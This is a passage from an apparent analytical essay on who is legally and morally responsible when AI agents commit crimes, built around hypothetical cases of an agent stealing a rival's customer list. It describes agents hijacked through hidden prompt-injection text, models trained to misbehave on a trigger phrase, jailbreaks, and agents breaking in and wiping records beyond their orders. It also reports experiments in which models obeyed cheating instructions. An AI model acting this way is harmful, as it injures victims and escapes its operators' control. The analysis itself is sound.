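The director in Case A could therefore lie about a hijacking and might get away with it if the evidence were thin. But a hijacked agent often leaves better records than a hijacked home computer did in 2001. Prompt injection works through text that the model reads, so a provider that hosts the model and keeps complete logs has a copy of any hidden instructions. An investigator could then test the director's claim:

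1. Search the model's input for the alleged instructions. The search should use the original data, because some hidden characters do not appear on a screen.
2. Check how the instructions arrived. A passage inside a web page supports the claim, whereas a message from the director's own account does not, unless somebody had stolen the password.
3. Compare the times. If the agent was already testing the rival's passwords before it read the page, the page did not start the break-in.
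4. Find out where the stolen data went and who used it. A hijacker would have little reason to send the list to the director's sales team.
5. Repeat the task in an isolated copy of the network, with and without the passage.

An operator could also stage a hijacking by publishing the instructions on a web page and sending the agent to read them. The log would look much like the one in Case D, so investigators would need evidence from outside it. They could check who controlled the page, when the instructions appeared, and why the agent visited it. The claim of hijacking would be more believable if the agent had found the page through an ordinary search than if the operator had given it the exact address on the morning the page went online.

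If the provider's log is complete and contains no suspicious instructions, prompt injection is unlikely, but other kinds of hijacking might still have occurred. A thief could have used the director's account, and the login records might then show an unfamiliar device. Somebody could also have tampered with the agent's software, or trained the model to misbehave in response to an ordinary-looking phrase. Investigators would have to examine the software and the model to rule those out.

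The hardest case for the prosecution would be an operator who ran an open-weight model at home and kept no logs. The jury might have little more evidence than Caffrey's did. A guilty operator therefore has a reason to delete records, although a prosecutor could use a suspiciously timed deletion as evidence of guilt. An innocent operator would want the logs kept, and should ask any provider that has them to preserve them before they are routinely deleted.

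A real hijacking would excuse the director only for what the hijacker caused. Suppose the director ordered the theft and the agent, while carrying it out, read a hidden instruction to send a second copy of the list to a stranger. The director would still be guilty of the original theft. In Case D, where the director did not want any theft, the rival could still claim that it was careless to give the agent so much access and so little supervision while letting it read untrusted pages.

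### The AI is the real offender

An AI agent cannot be a defendant under current law, so courts can usually avoid asking what it intended. According to a Reuters report on Stockopedia, one judge at the hearing in Amazon's case against Perplexity asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" The court did not need to answer because, as the digital rights group EFF explains, the agent's intent was irrelevant once the court had decided it was a tool.

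Calling the agent a tool did not settle which humans are responsible for its actions. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the judges, who expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for what the agent does in other contexts, including in civil claims for wrongful harm.

Legislators could make AI systems legal persons, as they did with companies. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, but the European Union never adopted it. Idaho and Utah have since passed laws against recognising AI systems as legal persons.

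An AI system can already do things that would make a human guilty of a crime. In December 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, planning to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had discussed the plan with a chatbot companion on the app Replika, which had called it "very wise". Krook argues that a human who gave the same encouragement would probably have been guilty as an accessory, since English courts require very little encouragement. The example in *R v Giannetto* (1997) was a husband who hears that somebody intends to kill his wife and answers "oh goody". The judge in Chail's case accepted that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for his crime, but still sentenced him to nine years.

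#### The case for punishing AI systems

Gabriel Hallevy, who applied the rule on "natural and probable consequences" to AI in 2010, also proposed convicting AI systems directly. He argued that a crime requires only an act and a state of mind, and that a machine can have both. It acts when it controls a robotic arm or other mechanism, it knows facts when it receives and analyses information about them, and it intends a result when it works towards it as a goal. On this view, the agent in Case A intended to copy the customer list. Hallevy suggested that deleting the system would replace execution, taking it out of service would replace prison, and community work could replace a fine.

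Hallevy's definition of intention can apply to software because it doesn't require consciousness. But it is too broad, because it also covers a chess program working towards checkmate and the agent in Case D, which worked towards sending a stranger the list because hidden text told it to. Criminal law also usually expects offenders to be able to understand that they should not do something and to be answerable for doing it anyway. People disagree about whether an AI system could ever meet that condition.

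Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch avoided much of this dispute in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They observed that the law already punishes companies and has strict liability offences. Convicting an AI could also publicly condemn what happened to the victim, and could make developers and owners more careful if they stood to lose a valuable system. But they concluded that punishing AI was not justified. It would require radical changes to the law and could have serious drawbacks, whereas modest changes to the criminal law for humans, perhaps with wider civil liability, would deal with most of the problem.

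In *Hard AI Crime* (2024), Elina Nerantzi and Giovanni Sartor define a hard AI crime as one in which an AI system does something that would be criminal for a human, but no human or machine can fairly be blamed. Their main example is a trading system that manipulates a market despite its designer's best efforts. They propose deterring such systems through rules separate from criminal law, rather than trying to blame them.

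Their argument draws on the economic theory of crime, in which an offender compares the expected gain with the expected penalty. If *p* is the chance of getting caught and *s* is the penalty, crime is worthwhile only when the gain exceeds *p* × *s*. Suppose a trading system could make $50,000 by manipulating a market and had a 10% chance of getting caught. A penalty above $500,000 would make manipulation a bad choice. Nerantzi and Sartor argue that a machine that weighs gains against penalties can respond to that calculation without feeling shame or fear, and perhaps more reliably than a human would.

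This is a good answer to the objection that machines cannot suffer, but it works only if somebody makes the penalty part of what the system optimises. Many trading programs calculate expected profits explicitly. An agent built around a language model usually does not keep a running total of its gains and fines, so its developer would have to train it to avoid crime or its operator would have to instruct it to. The director in Case A would not want to give that instruction. Case A is also not a hard AI crime, because there is a human to blame. The proposal is more relevant to Case C.

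#### What would the AI lose?

Krook rejects punishing AI agents, partly because they have no bodies to imprison and no concept of freedom. He compares them to psychopaths, who may promise to reform without feeling any guilt. An agent can apologize convincingly in one session and commit the same crime in the next.

Supporters can reply that a company has no body either, and courts often fine companies. A legislature could let an agent own money and require it to hold enough to pay for the harm it might cause. This would help victims, but someone would have to supply the money. If the director put £1,000 in the agent's account and the agent stole a list worth £1 million, the court could take only the £1,000 unless it could also pursue the director. A larger compulsory fund or an insurance policy would solve that problem. It would be a sensible way to compensate victims, and it would not require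 convicting the agent.

It is also unclear which agent a court should punish. Krook points out that a user whose session is shut down can open a new one and commit the same crime again. Punishing the whole model would affect sessions that had no part in the crime. If a million people were using the model when the director's agent stole the list, withdrawing it would inconvenience all of them. An ID for each agent would not help much, since a new agent could get a new ID.

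The best reply is that copies of a model, unlike a criminal's innocent relatives, share the same training. A tendency that led one copy to break into a server may therefore exist in all of them, and retraining could remove it from every copy at once. That is a strong argument for correcting or withdrawing a model after Case C, but doing so doesn't require finding the model guilty, just as regulators can recall faulty cars without finding the cars guilty. In Case A, the theft may reveal more about the director than about the model, and if the model's files are already public, nobody can recall every copy.

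Krook also mentions that a platform could make agents identify themselves and read about the punishments of earlier agents before letting them in. Such a warning might influence some models, since models respond to what they read. But a plain instruction to obey the platform's rules might work just as well, and an operator with a criminal purpose could tell the agent to ignore either.

#### Would the human escape?

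The most serious objection to finding an AI agent guilty of a crime is that it would help guilty people avoid responsibility. A company could blame its agent, agree to have it deleted and carry on with a new copy. Prosecutors with limited time might settle for convicting the agent when they could not easily prove what its operator had intended.

Hallevy argued that the AI system's liability would add to that of any human involved, not replace it. Two people who commit a burglary together are both guilty, and neither can use the other's conviction as a defence. A legislature could write this principle into law and forbid judges to reduce the director's sentence because the agent was also convicted. That would close the formal loophole, but a jury might still feel that someone had already been held responsible for the crime, and prosecutors would have no more time to investigate the director.

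The law can give AI agents duties without making them criminals. Krook describes a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues that would require developers to build "law-following" agents. Operators could be strictly liable for deploying agents that did not obey the law, and users could have a duty to avoid such agents. Under this proposal, an agent that agreed to steal a customer list would count as a defective product, and the director who ordered the theft would still be guilty of it.

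## Does the agent's autonomy leave nobody responsible?

A court can convict somebody who does not deserve blame, so settling the law does not settle the moral question. The philosophers who first described a responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody deserves blame, wrote before today's AI agents existed and mostly had in mind harm that no human wanted. The gap would matter much more if people who deliberately give an agent a criminal goal also did not deserve blame for the resulting harm.

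### The argument for a gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) starts from the ordinary view that people are responsible only for what they control. To have control, they must know the relevant facts and be free to choose between alternatives. A manufacturer passes control of a machine to its operator through the operating manual, which specifies what the machine will do. Even a candle has an unwritten manual, so someone who burns their house down with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

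Machines that learn do not fit this pattern. In one of Matthias's examples, an office lift that adapts to the flow of people through a building leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. The lift also learns by trial and error, so occasional mistakes are part of how it works, and a better engineer could not have removed them. Matthias's other examples are a Mars rover that falls into a hole, a false diagnosis of cancer, and a robot dog that injures a child.

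Three years later, Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made a similar argument about weapons. The reasoning they share has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People deserve blame for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it and could have foreseen what it would do.
2. The operator of an autonomous machine sometimes lacks that control and foresight.
3. Its developers sometimes lack them too.
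4. The machine itself cannot deserve blame.
5. Therefore, autonomous machines sometimes cause harm for which nobody deserves blame.

Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could attack the wrong targets, and Sparrow thinks blaming them for what a machine does after learning from experience would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The machine chose the target, not the commanding officer, but Sparrow argues that blame makes sense only for something people could punish, and punishment requires real suffering. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who can act independently but are too young to be fully responsible for what they do.

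Sparrow concludes that armies should not use these weapons, because a just war requires that somebody can be responsible for each death. Matthias thinks that giving up learning machines is unrealistic and that morality and the law will have to deal with the gap.

The argument depends heavily on how autonomous the machine is. Sparrow accepts that an officer who fires long-range artillery is responsible if a shell lands in the wrong place, and may also be responsible for a weapon that is merely unpredictable. The responsibility gap arises only when the machine is "really choosing" its targets. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* describes a strong form of autonomy, in which a machine acts for its own reasons and in light of its own experience. An agent that steals a customer list because the sales director told it to has much less autonomy, since the director set its goal, though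 it may choose the method.

### Retribution and many hands

Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), separates compensation from punishment. Strict liability or an insurance fund could compensate people harmed by robots even if nobody was at fault. But Danaher cites evidence that people who are harmed also want to find someone to blame and see that person punished in proportion to their guilt. As robots do more, they will cause more harm, and people will look for someone to punish. Danaher argues that neither the robots nor their makers will usually deserve punishment, so the desire for it will have no proper target, which he calls a retribution gap.

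Someone who believes in retribution could reply that if nobody deserves punishment, nobody is escaping it. Danaher accepts this but still thinks the frustrated desire to punish is dangerous. People might punish a scapegoat, or lose faith in the courts and take revenge themselves. He adds that opponents of retribution might see an opportunity to persuade the public that punishment should aim at reducing harm.

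Danaher's argument that nobody will deserve punishment covers robots, manufacturers and programmers, but not a customer who told the robot to hurt somebody. By his own test, people are culpable if they intended the harm, were recklessly indifferent to it or were grossly negligent. The director in Case A intended the theft and is therefore a proper target for the rival's anger.

Danaher also points out that large teams build sophisticated robots, which leaves each engineer with only a small share of the blame. This is the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a harm that none seems responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* explains that people and machines now share tasks in ways that make it hard to say who or what is responsible when something goes wrong. Krook applies the problem to AI agents, whose behaviour can reflect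 the developer's instructions, the user's prompt, the model's own output and messages from other agents. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of deployed agents, warns that when agents trigger one another, responsibility spreads across owners, users and designers.

However, one person's blame does not shrink just because others share it. If five people plan a burglary together, each of them is a burglar. The director's order is just as deliberate whether ten engineers or ten thousand worked on the model. Responsibility is harder to assign when many people contribute but nobody has the whole criminal purpose. Suppose one manager asks an agent to find out what the rival's customers want, a colleague gives it security-testing tools for a different job, and another colleague tells it not to stop until it has an answer. The agent then breaks into the rival's database. Each person may have been a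 little careless, but none of them wanted or expected a break-in.

### Replies to the argument

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) describes a debate between "fatalists", who think nobody can close the gap, and "deflationists", who think existing institutions can cope. Several replies question how much control a person needs to deserve blame.

A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time but is still to blame for hitting a pedestrian, because they chose to drink and then drive. Philosophers call this tracing, because it traces responsibility back to an earlier choice. In the same way, an operator who was asleep when the agent broke in at 2 a.m. can be responsible because they chose to start it the evening before. But tracing works only if the operator could have foreseen the danger when they made that choice, so whether it applies in Case C depends on whether the director had any warning.

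Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever a military robot does. They call this "blank check" responsibility. It would guarantee that somebody had to answer for the harm, which could be useful in an army or a large company. It is less convincing as an account of blame, because a general who agrees to answer for a robot's mistakes may have done nothing wrong. It also depends on people volunteering, which a thief is unlikely to do.

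A different reply is that responsibility does not require control of each step. Suppose a commander orders an autonomous drone to patrol an area and attack legitimate targets, and it bombs a particular truck. On one demanding definition, people control an outcome if it would happen in all relevantly similar situations where they gave the order, and in none where they did not. By that definition, the commander did not control the bombing of that truck, because the drone might easily have picked another target or none. But the commander did control whether there was any risk of a bombing, since without the order the drone would have stayed on the ground. The director in Case C similarly controlled the risk of a break-in. Controlling a risk is not enough for blame, because anybody who lends a friend a car controls a risk of an accident. It must also be a risk that the person should not have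 taken.

Other philosophers think the gap is overstated. Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that holding people responsible can take several forms. Even if nobody deserves resentment, the victim can still ask somebody to explain what happened, repair the damage and keep it from happening again. In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps: what is the problem?* (2022), Peter Königs challenges believers in the gap to say exactly when it occurs and why it would be so bad. People already accept that some accidents are nobody's fault, and Matthias himself notes that societies share the cost of them through taxes and insurance.

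Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argue in *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023) that there are no responsibility gaps. If a machine causes harm, either nobody is to blame, as in a pure accident, or people such as designers, manufacturers and regulators are indirectly to blame. They think the real problem is a "control gap", which exists when a machine poses more risk than is morally acceptable. The remedy is to make the machine safer before anyone uses it, since finding a culprit afterwards would not make it safer.

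The replies have different consequences for the four versions of the customer list theft.

| Reply | Case A: the director ordered the theft | Case B: the agent also wiped the order records | Case C: nobody ordered the break-in | Case D: a third party hijacked the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing | The order itself deserves blame | The director is to blame if damage was foreseeable | The director is to blame only if there were warning signs | The director is to blame only for carelessness that let the hijacking happen |
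| Control of the risk | The director created the risk and wanted the result | The director created the risk of damage for a criminal purpose | The director created a risk that may have been reasonable | The director created a risk, but the hijacker chose the harm |
| The gap is overstated | The director is plainly to blame | The director should at least repair the damage | It may be an accident that the director should help to put right | The hijacker is to blame |
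| Control gap | The agent should have refused, but this does not excuse the director | The agent was too destructive | The agent was too willing to break in | The agent was too easy to redirect |

### Why a malicious purpose leaves less of a gap

In Case A, the director did not know which weakness the agent would exploit, but did foresee the theft, because they had asked for it. A person who intends a result needs very little control over it to deserve blame. A sniper who fires from so far away that only one shot in twenty would hit is fully to blame if the victim dies, because the sniper was trying to kill someone. This is true even if the wind affected the bullet more than the sniper's skill did.

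Wood (2025), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, distinguishes systems that extend a person's will from systems that replace it, and argues that people can keep both control and responsibility when a system extends their will. The agent in Case A extends the director's will, but in Case C it replaces part of the director's judgement, because the director never decided whether the answer was worth committing a crime to get.

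Sparrow claims that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for its actions. This does not clear the director in Case A. A hired killer is far more autonomous than any AI agent, yet few people would call the killer's client innocent. Sparrow could reply that the client is to blame for ordering the murder and the killer for committing it. By the same reasoning, the director would be to blame for ordering the theft, which is a serious wrong in itself. A human thief would be guilty too, but the director's conduct is just as bad when the thief is an AI agent.

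A malicious operator may still not be to blame for everything that follows. In Case B, wiped records are the kind of damage anyone who orders a break-in should expect. If the missing records led through a series of freak events to a fire in the rival's warehouse, the director might be to blame for the theft and the damage but not for the fire. The same would be true of a human burglar. Perhaps nobody can explain why the agent wiped the records, either. Sparrow thinks the relatives of people killed in war are entitled to know why they were killed. The rival might want a similar explanation, which the director could not give.

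An agent could also outlast its operator. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that the usual approach of holding a machine's operator responsible doesn't work if there is no human operator. Suppose someone tells an agent to steal money, arranges for it to pay its own server bills, and dies. That person is to blame for the thefts that follow, but nobody can punish them or order them to stop the agent. If the original goal was lawful, and the operator could not have foreseen that the agent would start stealing years later, perhaps nobody is to blame.

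Many other apparent gaps in responsibility are gaps in evidence. Chocron and colleagues describe a romance-scam agent that talks to hundreds of victims, each of whom sees only an invented character. Somebody is responsible for the scam, but the victims do not know who, so it may look to them as though nobody is.

### Do people cheat more when a machine does it for them?

Some operators fall between Case A and Case C. They give an agent a goal and suspect it will break the rules to achieve that goal, but prefer not to ask. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested how common this is.

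In the first experiment, 597 people in the United States each saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for every point reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others had to use a simple computer program to report them, and the researchers assigned each of these participants one of three ways to instruct it.

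| Who reported the rolls, and how participants gave instructions | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| The participant reported them | About 95% |
| A program, following a rule that the participant set for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A program, trained on example data that the participant chose | About 50% |
| A program, following a dial that the participant set between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

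A second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, produced almost the same figures. Köbis and colleagues suggest that a vague instruction makes cheating morally easier, because people can profit without explicitly telling the program to lie. They may still have known what the program would do, because when the researchers showed the example data to a separate group, the most common prediction of its behavior was correct.

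The 15% figure probably exaggerates the difference. The dial had seven settings, and only the most accurate one counted as honest, so someone who turned it at random had about a 14% chance of seeming honest. But the main findings held when the researchers compared the reported rolls instead. The stakes were also tiny and the cheating had no obvious victim, so we can't tell from the experiment how many people would let an agent rob a rival.

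In a later experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and an AI model. By their own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and the researchers found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans. About half of the human agents refused to cheat fully when told to, even though the researchers paid them to follow instructions. In contrast, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of such requests, and Llama 3.3 complied with 79%.

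Köbis and colleagues then repeated the test with a tax game, in which people reported their earnings and 35% of what they declared went to the Red Cross. Across the two games, humans obeyed between about 25% and 40% of instructions to cheat fully. The models obeyed about 95% in the die game and 60% in the tax game. Adding an explicit ban on cheating to the end of the user's instructions reduced obedience the most, and a general reminder about fairness reduced it much less. All four models are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often.

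These results support part of the worry behind the responsibility gap. Some human helpers may refuse to help a dishonest person, and using a machine can remove that obstacle. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter from a US defence institute, warns that military leaders face a similar temptation, because layers of computation between a leader and a killing can act as "moral insulation" that makes the leader feel less personally responsible. But that feeling does not reduce anyone's responsibility. The participant who turned the dial to "maximize profit" chose to cheat just as much as one who typed in ten sixes.

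*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that people acted more for the good of their group when artificial agents played on their behalf, although other experiments have found that delegating to machines makes people behave worse. How people instruct a machine, and what they stand to gain, may matter more than delegation itself.

### Does delegation reduce blame?

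People can also use a human go-between to avoid blame. Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher showed this in *Shifting the Blame* (2012), an experiment with groups of four. One player could give everyone five points, or give nine each to themselves and a second player and one each to the other two. The first player could also let the second player decide. One of the two people who stood to lose could then pay to punish the others. When the second player made the unfair choice, that player received most of the punishment and the first player largely escaped it.

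A machine cannot take the punishment as a person can, but delegating to one may protect people from punishment even better than delegating to a person. In *Hiding Behind Machines* (2022), Till Feier, Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl reported a laboratory experiment in which decision-makers avoided punishment more easily when they delegated to a machine than when they delegated to another person. This is worrying for victims, although handing over a decision differs from ordering someone to do harm.

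Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested that difference. They asked people in Britain and the United States to read about an AI system that hacked bank accounts and to rate how much the user and the AI were each to blame, from 0 to 100. They varied the user's role in the hacking.

| What the user told the AI to do | User's average blame | AI's average blame |
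|---|---|---|
| Make money by hacking bank accounts | 87 | 47 |
| Make money | 50 | 74 |
| Neither: the AI chose its own goal and method | 49 | 73 |

When the user ordered the hacking, participants blamed the user far more than the AI, even though the AI carried it out. They blamed the AI more when the user only asked for money. They also judged people more harshly than machines in the same role. When the AI ordered the hacking and a person carried it out, participants gave the person an average blame rating of 87 and the AI 57.

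In another experiment, which bears on the problem of many hands, Carro and Lagnado divided the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. Average blame for a user who had only asked for money fell from 50 to 28, although the user had done nothing differently. Blame for a user who had ordered the hacking did not change significantly. In a further version, adding a careless developer to the story also lowered people's ratings of the user, mainly when the user had not ordered a crime.

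These are opinions about short fictional stories, and most people could be wrong about who deserves blame. The opinions still matter in practice because juries are made up of ordinary people. A lawyer defending the director in Case C might help the director considerably by describing every component of the agent and every company behind it. The same description would probably help much less in Case A, where the director ordered the theft.

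### The moral crumple zone

People can also make the opposite mistake and blame the nearest human, however little that person could have done. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares such a person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A human with limited control takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

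One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot switched itself off, so the pilots suddenly had to take control. They made serious mistakes and the plane stalled. Elish argues that blaming the pilots alone overlooks how automation had reduced their practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them at the worst moment.

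The person in the crumple zone can also be at fault. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking away from the road. But Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving, and had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company but charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

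Sparrow and Danaher both recognise the danger of blaming the wrong person. Sparrow worries that armies will hold an officer fully responsible for a machine's choice the officer could not control. Danaher recalls Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general whom the United States executed in 1946 for crimes his troops committed in the Philippines. Communications had broken down, and Yamashita may not have known about the crimes. Danaher fears a similar injustice if the law makes the heads of robotics companies answer for everything their machines do.

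Companies could easily create such positions around AI agents. Suppose a firm has a junior employee watch forty agents, with ten seconds to approve or reject each action. One agent asks permission to "sync external customer records", the employee clicks "approve", and the agent copies a rival's database. The employee is the easiest person to blame, because the log contains the employee's name and the time of the approval but not the names of the managers who designed the process. Yet those managers are more to blame, because the employee did not choose the goal, had no realistic chance to understand the request, and might have lost the job by rejecting too many requests.

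The director in Case A, by contrast, chose the goal, knew it was criminal, expected to profit from it and could have prevented the theft by not asking for it. Doing little of the work does not put an operator in a moral crumple zone. The operators behind the 2025 espionage campaign left most of the work to Claude Code, but they still picked the victims.

A guilty operator might falsely claim to have been a powerless supervisor who "only clicked approve". Investigators can test that claim by finding out who set the goal, what the person understood when they clicked, and whether they had the time and authority to refuse. If a junior employee realised that the agent was about to steal a database and approved it anyway, the employee would deserve some blame, but that would not reduce the blame of a manager who had ordered the theft.

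## When should the companies that make and host AI share the blame?

The sales director in Case A used a model that a developer had trained and a provider hosted. These companies are easier to find than most criminals and better able to pay, so a victim has good reason to sue them. But they did not want the theft, and their usage policies probably forbade it. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is still an open legal question.

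### Negligence

To win a negligence claim against the provider, the rival would have to prove that the provider owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a loss that the law compensates. The director's crime makes causation harder to prove, because a court may treat the director's deliberate act, rather than the provider's carelessness, as the legal cause of the loss.

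There is an exception for crimes that the defendant should have guarded against. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator left a client's front door unlocked while he went out for wallpaper, and a thief stole her jewellery. The decorator was liable because theft was the danger that locking the door would have guarded against. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), vandals set fire to an empty cinema and the fire damaged nearby buildings. The cinema's owner was not liable because it had no reason to expect arson. American courts make a similar distinction.

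AI companies would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen hacking, since they test their models for it and publish reports about customers who did it. Proving that a company had been careless would be harder. A criminal can get past good safeguards with a convincing lie, so one successful attack is weak evidence of negligence. The rival would have a much better case if the provider had ignored its own alerts about the director's account for a week.

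The type of loss matters too. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), local businesses lost customers when a leak drove residents away, but California's Supreme Court held that they could not recover purely financial losses through a negligence claim. The rival in Case A might face the same objection. Its claim for the wiped records in Case B would be stronger if the court treated data as property, which courts do not always do.

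### Product liability

In many American states, a product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Manufacturers have to allow for some misuse, but courts have generally refused to call a gun defective just because a criminal shot somebody with it.

Unlike a gun maker, an AI developer can train its product to refuse. The rival could give the director's prompts to five competing models, and if four refused, that would be good evidence that a safer design existed. It would be weaker evidence if the director had spent days finding a jailbreak for this model. American courts disagree about when software counts as a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim against the chatbot company Character.AI proceed, but only over defects in the app, not over ideas its chatbots had expressed.

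The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, expressly includes software and covers products that go on the market after 8 December 2026. An injured person has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company that sells an agent under its own brand counts as a manufacturer, even if another company trained the model.

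Under the directive, a manufacturer's liability to the victim is also not reduced when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage. A developer whose agent was defective could not have its liability to the victim reduced on the grounds that a criminal had given the agent the order.

However, many victims of malicious agents cannot use the directive, because it covers only some kinds of harm to individuals.

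| What the agent did on a criminal's orders | Could the victim claim, if the agent was defective? |
|---|---|
| Shut down hospital equipment, injuring a patient | Yes, for the injury |
| Wiped a family's photographs | Yes, for the loss of private data |
| Tricked a pensioner out of their savings | Not for the savings, but possibly for medically recognised psychological harm |
| Copied a rival firm's customer list | No, because the victim is a company |

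Proving a defect may also be difficult. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a court must consider its "reasonably foreseeable use". A developer could argue that a week-long effort to defeat its safeguards was not such a use. The victim could reply that everyone in the industry knows about jailbreaks. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect if the victim shows that one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Developers of free, open-source software are exempt if they supply it outside any commercial activity.

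A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped businesses as well as individuals by making it easier to obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, letting courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

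Recent hacks by AI agents have revived the argument. In October 2026, the Socialist MEP Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake", and Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared AI companies to the maker of an exploding phone charger. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. But those rules mainly govern how companies behave, and a firm that has lost its customer list also needs a way to recover its losses.

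### Aiding a crime and vicarious liability

A company that unknowingly helps a criminal is not an accomplice. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued social media companies for hosting the group's material. The US Supreme Court rejected the claim because aiding and abetting required conscious and culpable participation, and the companies had treated the group like any other user. An AI provider that serves millions of customers under the same terms could make this argument too.

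The argument weakens once the provider knows what a particular customer intends. In *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), a drug company kept selling a small-town doctor far more morphine than he could lawfully have used, and encouraged him to buy more. The Supreme Court upheld the company's conviction for conspiracy. An AI company that read the director's plan and then offered a discount for heavier use would risk a similar conviction.

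English law can convict a supplier that doesn't care whether the crime happens. In *National Coal Board v Gamble* (1958), a weighbridge operator told a lorry driver that his load was illegally heavy. The driver said he would take the risk, and the operator gave him the ticket he needed to leave. The Coal Board was guilty of aiding the offence. An English prosecutor might therefore have a case against a provider whose staff understood the director's plan but kept the account open. A suspicious score from an automated filter would be much weaker evidence of knowledge.

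Vicarious liability makes one party pay for another's wrong, usually an employer for an employee's. It fits the AI company badly, because the director in Case A is the company's customer and the agent is not a person who can commit a wrong. Even if a court treated the agent as an employee, it would have to decide who the employer was. In *Mersey Docks v Coggins & Griffith* (1946), a harbour authority hired out a crane with its driver, who injured somebody. The authority remained liable because the hirer could tell the driver what to move but not how to work the crane. An AI provider also has some control over how its model works, but the director chose the wrongful act. The director's own firm is a more natural target, because the director stole the list to win business for it.

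### Tools built for hacking

Some developers build software specifically for breaking into computers. Honest security testers need such tools, so the maker's purpose can be as hard to prove as the operator's.

ARTEX, an AI hacking tool, appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub on 26 July 2026. Its developer, who uses the name Autumn-27, withdrew it on 8 October, according to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026), but other people had already copied it. The FBI warned on 13 November that attackers were still using copies and a paid edition. Its alert linked ARTEX to attacks on South Korean financial institutions in which criminals took personal information about some 67,000 people. Autumn-27 said the tool was for learning, research and authorised testing, and denied any connection with the attacks.

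Under section 3A of Britain's Computer Misuse Act, supplying a tool like ARTEX is a crime only if the supplier intends it to be used for computer crime or believes it is likely to be. A disclaimer is some evidence of innocent intent, but weak evidence if the developer's private messages contradict it. Anyone who started selling the tool after the FBI's warning would find it harder to claim ignorance. ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so attackers have to connect it to one. If they choose a hosted model, its provider may be able to stop them.

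The prosecution of Jitesh Thakkar shows how hard it can be to prove that someone who built what a customer asked for shared the customer's purpose. Thakkar's company wrote software for Navinder Sarao, a British trader who later admitted spoofing, a form of market manipulation. One feature kept Sarao's orders at the back of the queue, where they were unlikely to lead to a trade. American prosecutors charged Thakkar with conspiracy and with aiding and abetting spoofing. At his trial in 2019, the judge acquitted him of conspiracy and the jury could not agree on the other charges, which prosecutors then dropped.

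Prosecutors did better against Taylor Huddleston, who sold NanoCore, a program that let buyers secretly control other people's computers. He had advertised it on a forum popular with hackers. In 2017 he pleaded guilty to aiding and abetting computer intrusions, and he was later sentenced to 33 months in prison. A developer's choice of where to advertise and whom to help can be better evidence of their purpose than the code is.

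### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

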